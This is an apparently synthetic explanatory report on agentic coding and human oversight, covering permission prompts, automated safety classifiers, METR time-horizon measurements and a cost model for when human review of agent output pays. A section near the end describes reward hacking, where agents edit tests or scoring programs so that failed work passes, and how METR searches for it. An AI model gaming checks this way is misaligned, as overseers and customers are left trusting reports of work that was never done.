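# How Long Humans Will Stay in the Loop of AI Software Development, and What Compute Costs Imply

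## What does the human do in an agentic coding loop, and what would it mean for the requirement to end?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. It reads code, edits files, runs commands and looks at the results, repeating these steps until it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Earlier coding assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, whereas an agent takes on a whole task, such as tracking down a bug or adding a feature.

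Agents became a routine tool during 2026. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March and of more than 40% in September, about 110 million that month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, which its author submits for review before anyone merges it. GitHub's figures count activity and don't measure the quality of the drafts.

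At most firms, people still set the task, approve the risky steps, review the result and answer for it. Engineers call such a person a human in the loop, meaning someone who must act before an agent's work can go ahead or take effect. "The window" is the period in which agents do most of the coding but still require such a person. A human in the loop does several jobs, and the length of the window depends on which one is meant.

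### One change, from request to deployment

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for shipping when they use a discount code. An engineer asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. This request is the first point at which a person acts, and it sets much of the task's scope. If the engineer doesn't say whether to refund customers who have already overpaid, the agent has only the request, the project's files and any standing instructions from the team to go on.

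The agent's language model produces only text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds each result back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For a request to fix failing tests, it lists six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit the code, and run the tests again. The agent would fix the shipping fault in much the same way, perhaps first writing a test that reproduces the double charge.

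Each cycle costs money because providers bill for the tokens a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, as distinct from training, which creates the model. An agent working through a long task can use far more inference than a chatbot answering a question, because the harness keeps feeding files and error messages back into the model.

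The engineer can step in at several points during the run. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent proposes a plan and doesn't edit the source files until the engineer approves it. In manual mode, the agent also waits for permission before each file edit and each command. Edits are less risky than commands because the harness saves a copy of every file before changing it. It doesn't copy live databases, so a command that deletes customer orders may be impossible to undo. The engineer can also stop the agent with a keystroke, or type a correction that the model reads once the current commands finish.

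Sometimes the agent stops on its own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the most common reason, at 35% of such stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). If neither happens, an ordinary run ends when the model judges the task complete, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains, and that judgement can be wrong.

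The agent then opens a pull request. A reviewer, often a colleague of the engineer who made the request, reads the code changes and approves them or asks for revisions. Someone merges the change. Deployment then puts it on the servers that handle real orders, which at many firms happens automatically. If the fix turns out to waive shipping for everybody, an agent can reverse it, and perhaps notice the problem, but a person or a company has to explain the loss.

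People and agents already divide this work quite sharply. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. A model classified the decisions by reading transcripts. The sample excludes runs with nobody at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so the 70% applies only to sessions with a person present.

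### Approving, interrupting, auditing

A person can oversee the shipping fix to very different degrees. Under step-by-step approval, the agent waits for a yes before each action. Under supervision with the power to interrupt, the agent proceeds unless someone stops it. Under auditing, nobody follows the run, and a person inspects the outcome or the logs later, possibly after the result has reached customers.

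Strictly speaking, only approval puts a human in the loop. Pull request review partly qualifies, because it checks a run that is already over but the merge still has to wait for it. A team can therefore stop requiring human approval for commands while still requiring it for merges. Nuro, a customer in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), does this with research agents that work overnight and leave finished pull requests for engineers to review in the morning.

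At the start of 2026 most supervision was still close. Engineers at Anthropic used AI in roughly 60% of their work but said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their tasks, according to Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report*. In usage data that Anthropic published in February, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

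Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though how often people interrupt the agent is little evidence of whether they do so at the right moments. Most unattended stretches were short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes.

The same study also found less human supervision on harder tasks. Among requests made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents, some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, probably because people don't want to approve several hundred steps one at a time.

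By the summer, step-by-step approval had largely become a formality. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were evidently still reading them.

Anthropic responded by changing the default. In February, Claude Code required manual approval by default. From August 14, new sessions on individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns to manual approval. Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode for all users who have not chosen another setting.

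The company's main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue accounted for part of the gap, since testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding a tester's review to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

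Two things weaken this evidence somewhat. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working in a mock environment where they had nothing to lose. An engineer looking at a command aimed at her own company's database would surely do better than 13.6%, though she would still get tired. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation is a poor safeguard, but points out that the classifier also missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

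Data from outside the vendors also show agents writing much of the code, but with more mixed results. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected some 18,000 agent sessions from public code repositories. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September. Over the whole collection, though, 45.7% of the Claude Code prompt turns analysed contained a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, and only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit (a saved change to the project). Public repositories may differ from corporate ones, but these users still did much of the judging themselves after handing the writing to agents.

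### Three meanings of "required"

The claim that software development still requires a human may be technical, meaning that the work is worse without one. It may be economic, meaning that the work costs more without one, once the firm counts the cost of failures as well as the person's time. Or it may be institutional, meaning that a law, contract or company policy requires a person's approval whether or not that approval improves anything.

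Humans still seem technically necessary for setting goals and judging results. In Anthropic's session data, people whom the classifier rated as novices at the task reached verified success (a judged success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for groups rated intermediate or higher. Knowledge of the problem helped more than programming skill. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. However, the data compare better and worse informed humans, so they cannot show what the agent would have achieved without a human. A model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts.

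The economic requirement for a human can end while the technical one remains. Addy Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than a senior engineer can read it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. A reviewer who read it all would find mistakes, but for much of that output, leaving the mistakes in may cost less than paying someone to find them.

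The reverse can also happen. An agent could eventually fix the shipping fault alone by searching the whole code base, but an engineer who points it to the right file in two minutes saves an hour's worth of tokens. The agent no longer needs her to get the right answer, but the firm still saves money by having her there.

Rules can outlast the reasons for them, as permission prompts show. For routine commands, the 1,053-tester experiment suggests that the technical case for asking a person is now weak. The economic case has weakened too. Anthropic says that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although this may be because keen users adopted it first. But a company's administrator can switch auto mode off for the whole organisation with one setting, and employees there will then keep clicking "approve" because company policy requires it.

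Rules that require a human can also be dropped too early. In the quarter of sessions that began with permission checks off, users had given up the human check on commands without replacing it with the classifier. *SWE-chat* found that commits from sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand added lines as human-only commits. Differences in the kinds of project may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that people sometimes stepped back while they were still useful.

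A forecast that "humans will leave the loop by 2028" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which point in the process it covers and which sense of "required" it uses. For the shipping fix, human approval of individual commands may already be unnecessary in all three senses, while the shop's bank may continue for another decade to require a named person to be responsible for every change to payment code.

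Those who expect a short window think agents are improving so fast that within a few years at most a person will add nothing at nearly any of these points. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the present a "centaur phase". Others expect the person's role to change but persist, because people work out what they want partly by seeing what they get. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call human-centred interaction "not a temporary workaround for immature models". The price of inference matters to both views. Cheap inference lets a firm pay for more agents to check the first one's work, but it also multiplies the changes awaiting a decision. Expensive inference makes it worth paying a person to choose which tasks to run and to stop the ones going wrong.

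## How long a task can agents finish alone, and how reliably?

People who expect humans to leave the loop soon usually start from the time horizon, a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week on roughly half their attempts.

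The equivalent figure in early 2025 was one hour, so this is a very large change. But it doesn't justify removing human reviewers, because half the attempts still fail and METR's tasks are tidier than most engineering work.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

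METR then connects a model to a harness, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and launches six independent runs of every task in the main suite. Each run has a token and time limit, and a program scores the result.

This produces a record of successes and failures at many task lengths, to which METR fits a logistic curve. If *t* is the time a human needs and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

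success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives 50%. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. With β equal to 1, that length is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also doesn't count a series of short jobs as a long task, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

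### From five hours to a working week

At the start of 2026 the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published that January, gave a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes and enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The horizon's doubling time depends on the starting year, at 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

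The suite was already short of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The shortage became clear with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Weeks earlier, in January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative. Cotra noted that, of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

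In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The exponential trend continued. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older doubling time of seven months.

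The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons' absolute lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another. A 40-hour horizon might then really be 17 hours, or 92. At the current pace, though, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR assigned its stronger people to the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

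Some doublings of AI time horizons may be easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This makes earlier growth look more impressive relative to growth in 2026, because the leading models had passed the half-hour mark by early 2025.

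METR's update reported much weaker results for models on work that calls for judgment. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR does see improvement in evaluation design, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". But nobody has a doubling time for judgment, and Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to stay hard to establish.

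Part of the reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well when a computer can score the result quickly and clearly, as a test suite does for code, but badly when the score is vague or arrives months later, as with choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the same split in other data. The three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

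Software development includes both kinds of work. An agent that fixes the online shop's double shipping charge can check within seconds whether the total is now right. Deciding whether the shop should refund customers who overpaid, or predicting whether the new code will be hard to maintain in three years, is much more like designing an evaluation.

### Why 50% is too low

An agent working at its 50% horizon fails about half the time, and its failures look like finished work. A firm that gave it a hundred such tasks and merged all the results would add about fifty faulty changes to its product. If the firm pays someone to find them, it still has a human in the loop. The success rate it needs before it can drop the reviewer depends on how much harm a failure would do. An 80% success rate may be enough for an internal chart, but 99% may be too low for payment code.

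The simplest estimate of how much shorter the tasks must be comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work, and that one failure anywhere ruins the task. Success then decays with length the way a radioactive sample decays with time:

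success = 2^(−*t*/*T*50),

where *T*50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for the task length *t* at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives *t* = *T*50 × log₂(1/*p*). The table applies this formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column shows how long agents would take to reach 40 hours at each reliability level if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

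| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length for a 40-hour agent | Months until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 6 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours | 10 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 35 minutes | 22 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes | 34 |

The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes six doublings, or 22 months at METR's current pace and about four years at the seven-month doubling time Ord used. On this model, an agent that in November 2026 has an even chance of completing a week-long task would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half an hour. Its successors would reach 99% on week-long tasks around the autumn of 2028.

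The figures for 99% are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a horizon at that level because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. But METR expects the 99% trend to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which had almost identical doubling times in the original data (212 and 213 days).

### Where the measurements depart from the model

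Measured 80% horizons have tended to be shorter than the constant-failure-rate model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, compared with a predicted 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. Later AI models fell further below the prediction. METR's figures for GPT-5, relayed on the forum LessWrong by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. The predicted 80% horizon was 44 minutes. The ratio for OpenAI's earlier o3 was 0.22.

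This matters most at high reliability. If METR's logistic curve, with the steepness that fits GPT-5's two horizons, held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about 1/280 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than nine minutes, and raising its 99% horizon to 40 hours would take eight doublings, or 29 months. The 22 months in the table may therefore be optimistic, though GPT-5 is now an old model and two points are weak evidence for a curve.

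Two mechanisms could make success fall off this gradually. The failure rate may decline as a task goes on, for instance because agents that misread the request go wrong early and the rest are less likely to fail. Ord now favours this explanation and thinks the constant rate is probably wrong. Alternatively, tasks of the same length may differ greatly in difficulty. The average success rate across easy and hopeless tasks would then fall slowly even if the failure rate within each task were constant, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote.

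Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no horizon curve of this shape can show whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task proceeds, however precisely METR measures it. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. An agent with a constant failure rate is as likely to succeed four times in a row at a task as to succeed once at a task four times as long, so its horizon for four straight successes should be four times shorter than its ordinary one. An analysis of METR's runs that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this implies that failure becomes more likely as a task proceeds, the opposite of what Ord now believes.

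That reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a small version of this assumption in four experiments with two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy every time on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real code, but the results make it hard to defend any simple account based on a failure rate per minute.

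The agreement between runs is more useful to a firm than the shape of the curve. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Across METR's data, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. So a team that learns which tasks its agent always gets right can stop checking those well before its average success rate reaches 99%. Rerunning the same agent on tasks it always fails mostly wastes tokens. At present, the engineer who decides what to delegate is largely responsible for working out which tasks belong in which group.

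People do better on long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts. METR's human testers succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. From that, the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the testers' actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at noticing and fixing their earlier mistakes, but the figure could also come from averaging over testers of different ability.

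### Tests on real work

The best data on agents doing actual jobs come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which estimates how often the company's agents finished, without anyone stepping in, the research tasks its staff delegated to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

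These are large gains in seven months, from a much lower base than METR's chart suggests. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, while METR's chart puts GPT-6 Astra's at about a working week.

Task length also explains little of the failure. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of the tasks would have cut October's 46% success rate to 21%, but the actual figure was 35%. The type of work made a bigger difference. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. The second figure is more relevant to software development, but it concerns specialised code at the edge of what engineers know how to do, and most business software is easier.

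OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing tasks better. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when it looks suitable, which could explain why the longer tasks did comparatively well.

OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers, who had mixed opinions of the results. They complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment, and said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped generate key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

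Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the most emphasis on the gap between benchmark and workplace performance. He extrapolated METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability and compared them with the same models' 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. His central estimate of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon works out to about 12 minutes.

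One objection Naam lists, that some tasks are impossible, deserves more weight than a ratio of 33 allows. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, but researchers at a company sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver in the form requested. If a quarter of requests were like that, no agent, however capable, could reach 80% at any task length, and its measured 80% horizon would collapse. Some of the gap may therefore reflect bad requests. But a firm still has to deal with bad requests, and it currently pays people partly to recognise them.

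In October, the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it expects of humans. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An Epoch researcher who had tried to hand over his own job to AI that February found that it failed at every task.

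Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two and four others, and none met the employee standard. October's 65% is a share of the requirements on Epoch's scoring sheets, not of tasks finished to standard. An article that meets two-thirds of its requirements still needs an editor. The test also had only eleven tasks. Work such as graphics and articles depends on taste and audience in a way that a bug fix doesn't, so the result is better evidence about judgment than about programming.

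### Clean tasks, newcomers and gaming the test

METR concedes much of the criticism of its benchmark. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, and even within the original suite, agents did worse on the messier tasks. When METR graded the overall quality of the work instead of whether it passed the automatic checks, performance dropped substantially. The tasks also involve no other agents and put few constraints on resources, so we can infer little from the horizon about what an agent's success costs.

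Measured horizons can instead understate what agents can do when the work has a very precise specification. Cotra points to agents that have written a browser or a C compiler, or ported a giant game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. A compiler has an unusually exact specification. Firms that can specify their software that exactly will probably be able to leave agents alone for longer than other firms can.

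Another criticism of METR's human baseline is that its testers are new to the code, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often finish much sooner, so a task that METR counts as two hours may be much shorter for the engineer the agent would replace. The published horizons therefore overstate how much of that engineer's day an agent can take over. But METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which is small compared with the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's.

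Finally, an agent can pass a test without doing the work, for example by altering the scoring program or writing code that only returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. If an agent makes the online shop's shipping test pass by editing the test, an automatic scorer records a success, but customers still pay twice. METR searches its runs for reward hacking with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. In the January revision of its suite, METR also changed or removed some tasks that were too easy to game. Any hack the reviewers miss inflates the horizon. METR's process takes one to two weeks per model and examines each run far more closely than a busy team examines a pull request.

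## When is human review worth its cost?

Once an agent is reliable enough, checking its work costs a firm more than the failures the check would prevent. Comparing these costs gives the success rate at which that happens.

### The break-even rule

Take a single task, such as the fix to the online shop's shipping charge. Six quantities matter:

- *a*, the cost of the agent's inference
- *p*, the chance that the agent's work is right
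- *r*, the cost of reviewing it
- *d*, the share of failures the reviewer catches
- *F*, the cost of fixing a failure the reviewer has caught
- *L*, the loss from an undetected failure, meaning faulty work that passes every check and takes effect

Without review, the firm pays for the inference and bears the full loss whenever the agent fails:

cost without review = *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*

With review, it also pays the reviewer, but some failures now cost *F* instead of *L*:

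cost with review = *a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)[*dF* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Subtracting one from the other, review pays when

*r* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *F*).

The right-hand side is the chance that the work is faulty, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times what the firm saves by fixing the fault before it takes effect.

To take made-up but reasonable numbers, suppose a review takes an hour of an engineer's time and costs $120, the reviewer catches 60% of failures, and fixing a caught failure costs $200. If an undetected failure costs $5,000 in refunds and support calls, review stops saving money once the agent succeeds more than 95.8% of the time. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the firm's expected cost per task is $500 without review and $332 with it, including the review itself, fixes and missed failures. At 98%, the expected cost is $100 without review and $162 with it,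 so the firm should skip the review.

| Loss from an undetected failure | Success rate above which review stops paying |
|---|---|
| $600 | 50% |
| $1,000 | 75% |
| $5,000 | 95.8% |
| $20,000 | 99.0% |
| $100,000 | 99.8% |
| $1 million | 99.98% |

The size of the loss matters much more than the reviewer's skill. In the $5,000 case, raising *d* from 60% to 90% only moves the threshold from 95.8% to 97.2%.

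If an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours fails at a constant rate throughout a task, it succeeds on 95.8% of tasks that take about two and a half hours and 99.8% of tasks that take about seven minutes. If its success rate instead follows the logistic curve that fits GPT-5's results, those task lengths fall to 50 minutes and just over one minute. OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on its own research tasks of two to four hours. At that rate, an hour's review pays for itself whenever an undetected failure would cost more than about $570.

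Factories have used a rule like this for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains W. Edwards Deming's version from *Out of the Crisis*, in which the cheapest policy, under certain conditions, is to inspect either every incoming part or none. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives almost the same inequality for software that reads figures from financial documents. It concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields whose errors have different consequences.

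*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta already uses to sort code changes by risk. Low-risk changes go live without human review after a series of automatic checks. These changes cause production incidents a fiftieth as often as others, and engineers reverse them a third as often. Since RADAR picks the safe changes, these figures don't show that human review was useless on the rest, but they suggest that Meta can identify many changes for which (1 − *p*)*L* is small.

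Reviewers can also vary how long they look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that becomes less productive with every minute. In one example, a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the agent fails more than 0.85% of the time. Above that level, each tenfold fall in the failure rate shortens the review by about 12 minutes, but the rate of escaped faults stays at 0.85%. If this is right, human reviews will become very short before they disappear, and customers won't see fewer bugs in the meantime.

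### What the price of inference changes

The inference cost *a* appears in both totals, so it cancels. If tokens became free, the firm would save *a* on every task whether or not anyone reviewed it, and the threshold would stay at 95.8%. Cheaper tokens alone therefore don't justify dropping review. Token prices directly affect the threshold only through *F*, and the effect is tiny. If fixing a caught failure took another $100 of inference, the threshold would fall to 95.7%.

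Token prices matter more because they affect what a firm can buy, such as repeated attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But a person or a program still has to identify the successful attempt. METR's data also show that repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way, so extra attempts help less than that figure suggests. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system that checks ten attempts and chooses between them, could still accept a wrong answer when all ten shared it.

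Cheap inference also makes automated review affordable. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time, so that human review is worth $288 per task in the $5,000 example. A checker that independently catches 60% of failures cuts the failure rate to 4%, provided the agent repairs everything the checker catches. Human review is then worth $115 per task but still costs $120, so the firm should stop paying for it. The margin is small, though. If the agent instead starts again after each caught failure, and its new attempts are no better than its first, about 4.3% of the accepted work is faulty and human review is worth a couple of dollars more than it costs.

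A 60% catch rate is also fairly high. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined findings of several AI reviewers matched 56.7% of planted errors. But the checks can cost far less than the $120 review. In *VeriHarness*, selection cost $1.44 per task with one model and $3.92 with another.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) put the total cost of a run with every step checked at 2.1 to 3.9 times that of an unchecked run. The extra cost hardly matters for a $2 run. For a $100 run, the checks would add $110 to $290, so paying a person $120 to read the result looks like good value.

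Stopping a failing run early also saves more money when inference is expensive. Suppose half of all runs fail, and an engineer who checks each run at its halfway point recognises half of the failures. Stopping those runs cuts total inference spending by an eighth. If each check takes two minutes, or $4 of the engineer's time, checking saves money when the average run would cost more than $32, ignoring any good runs the engineer stops by mistake.

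*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a small model that predicts failure from an agent's most recent steps. It cut the cost per solved task by 4.5% on one benchmark and by up to 31% on another where the runs cost more. Claude Opus 5 gave the best predictions in the study, but using it to watch the runs raised the cost per solved task by a third, because the watching cost more than it saved. Opus 5 cost about 30 cents per run, which would pay for nine seconds of the engineer's time, so having a human watch runs that cheap isn't worth the cost.

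It is also hard to tell which runs to stop. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs of coding agents. Its models could recognise a hard task from the early part of a run, but were no better than chance at telling failed from successful attempts at the same task. Letting runs continue solved more tasks at lower cost than restarting them in 216 of the 224 configurations tested. An early error is weak evidence that a run will fail, since *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs recover from at least one.

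An engineer may know things that aren't in the log, such as that the agent has misread the request, and can correct the agent without discarding its work. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a result from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which restarting runs with their earlier edits intact raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%. Expensive inference therefore seems a better reason to pay someone to choose and redirect tasks than to pay someone to watch for problems and stop runs.

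### False alarms, shared blind spots and queues

The simple rule assumes that reviewers never reject good work. Suppose they wrongly reject one good change in ten, and each mistake causes $200 of rework. That adds nearly $20 to the cost of a review and only slightly lowers the $5,000 threshold, from 95.8% to 95.2%. False alarms are a bigger problem for automated checks, because a person has to investigate the warnings. In data from Tencent, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that 76% of the warnings from conventional bug-finding tools were false, and that each took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. Inspecting three to six such warnings takes as long as the review that the checks were meant to replace.

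The value of review depends much more on whether the human and the checker miss the same errors. In the earlier example, where the checker leaves a 4% failure rate, review is worth $192 if the human catches all the remaining failures, and the firm should keep it. Review is worth $115 if the human catches 60% of them, and nothing if the human catches only errors the checker has already caught, even though 4% of the work is still faulty.

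The checker may also share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when both come from the same model family and the checker sees only the code. If the checker catches 30% of failures, the remaining failure rate is 7%, and human review is worth about $200.

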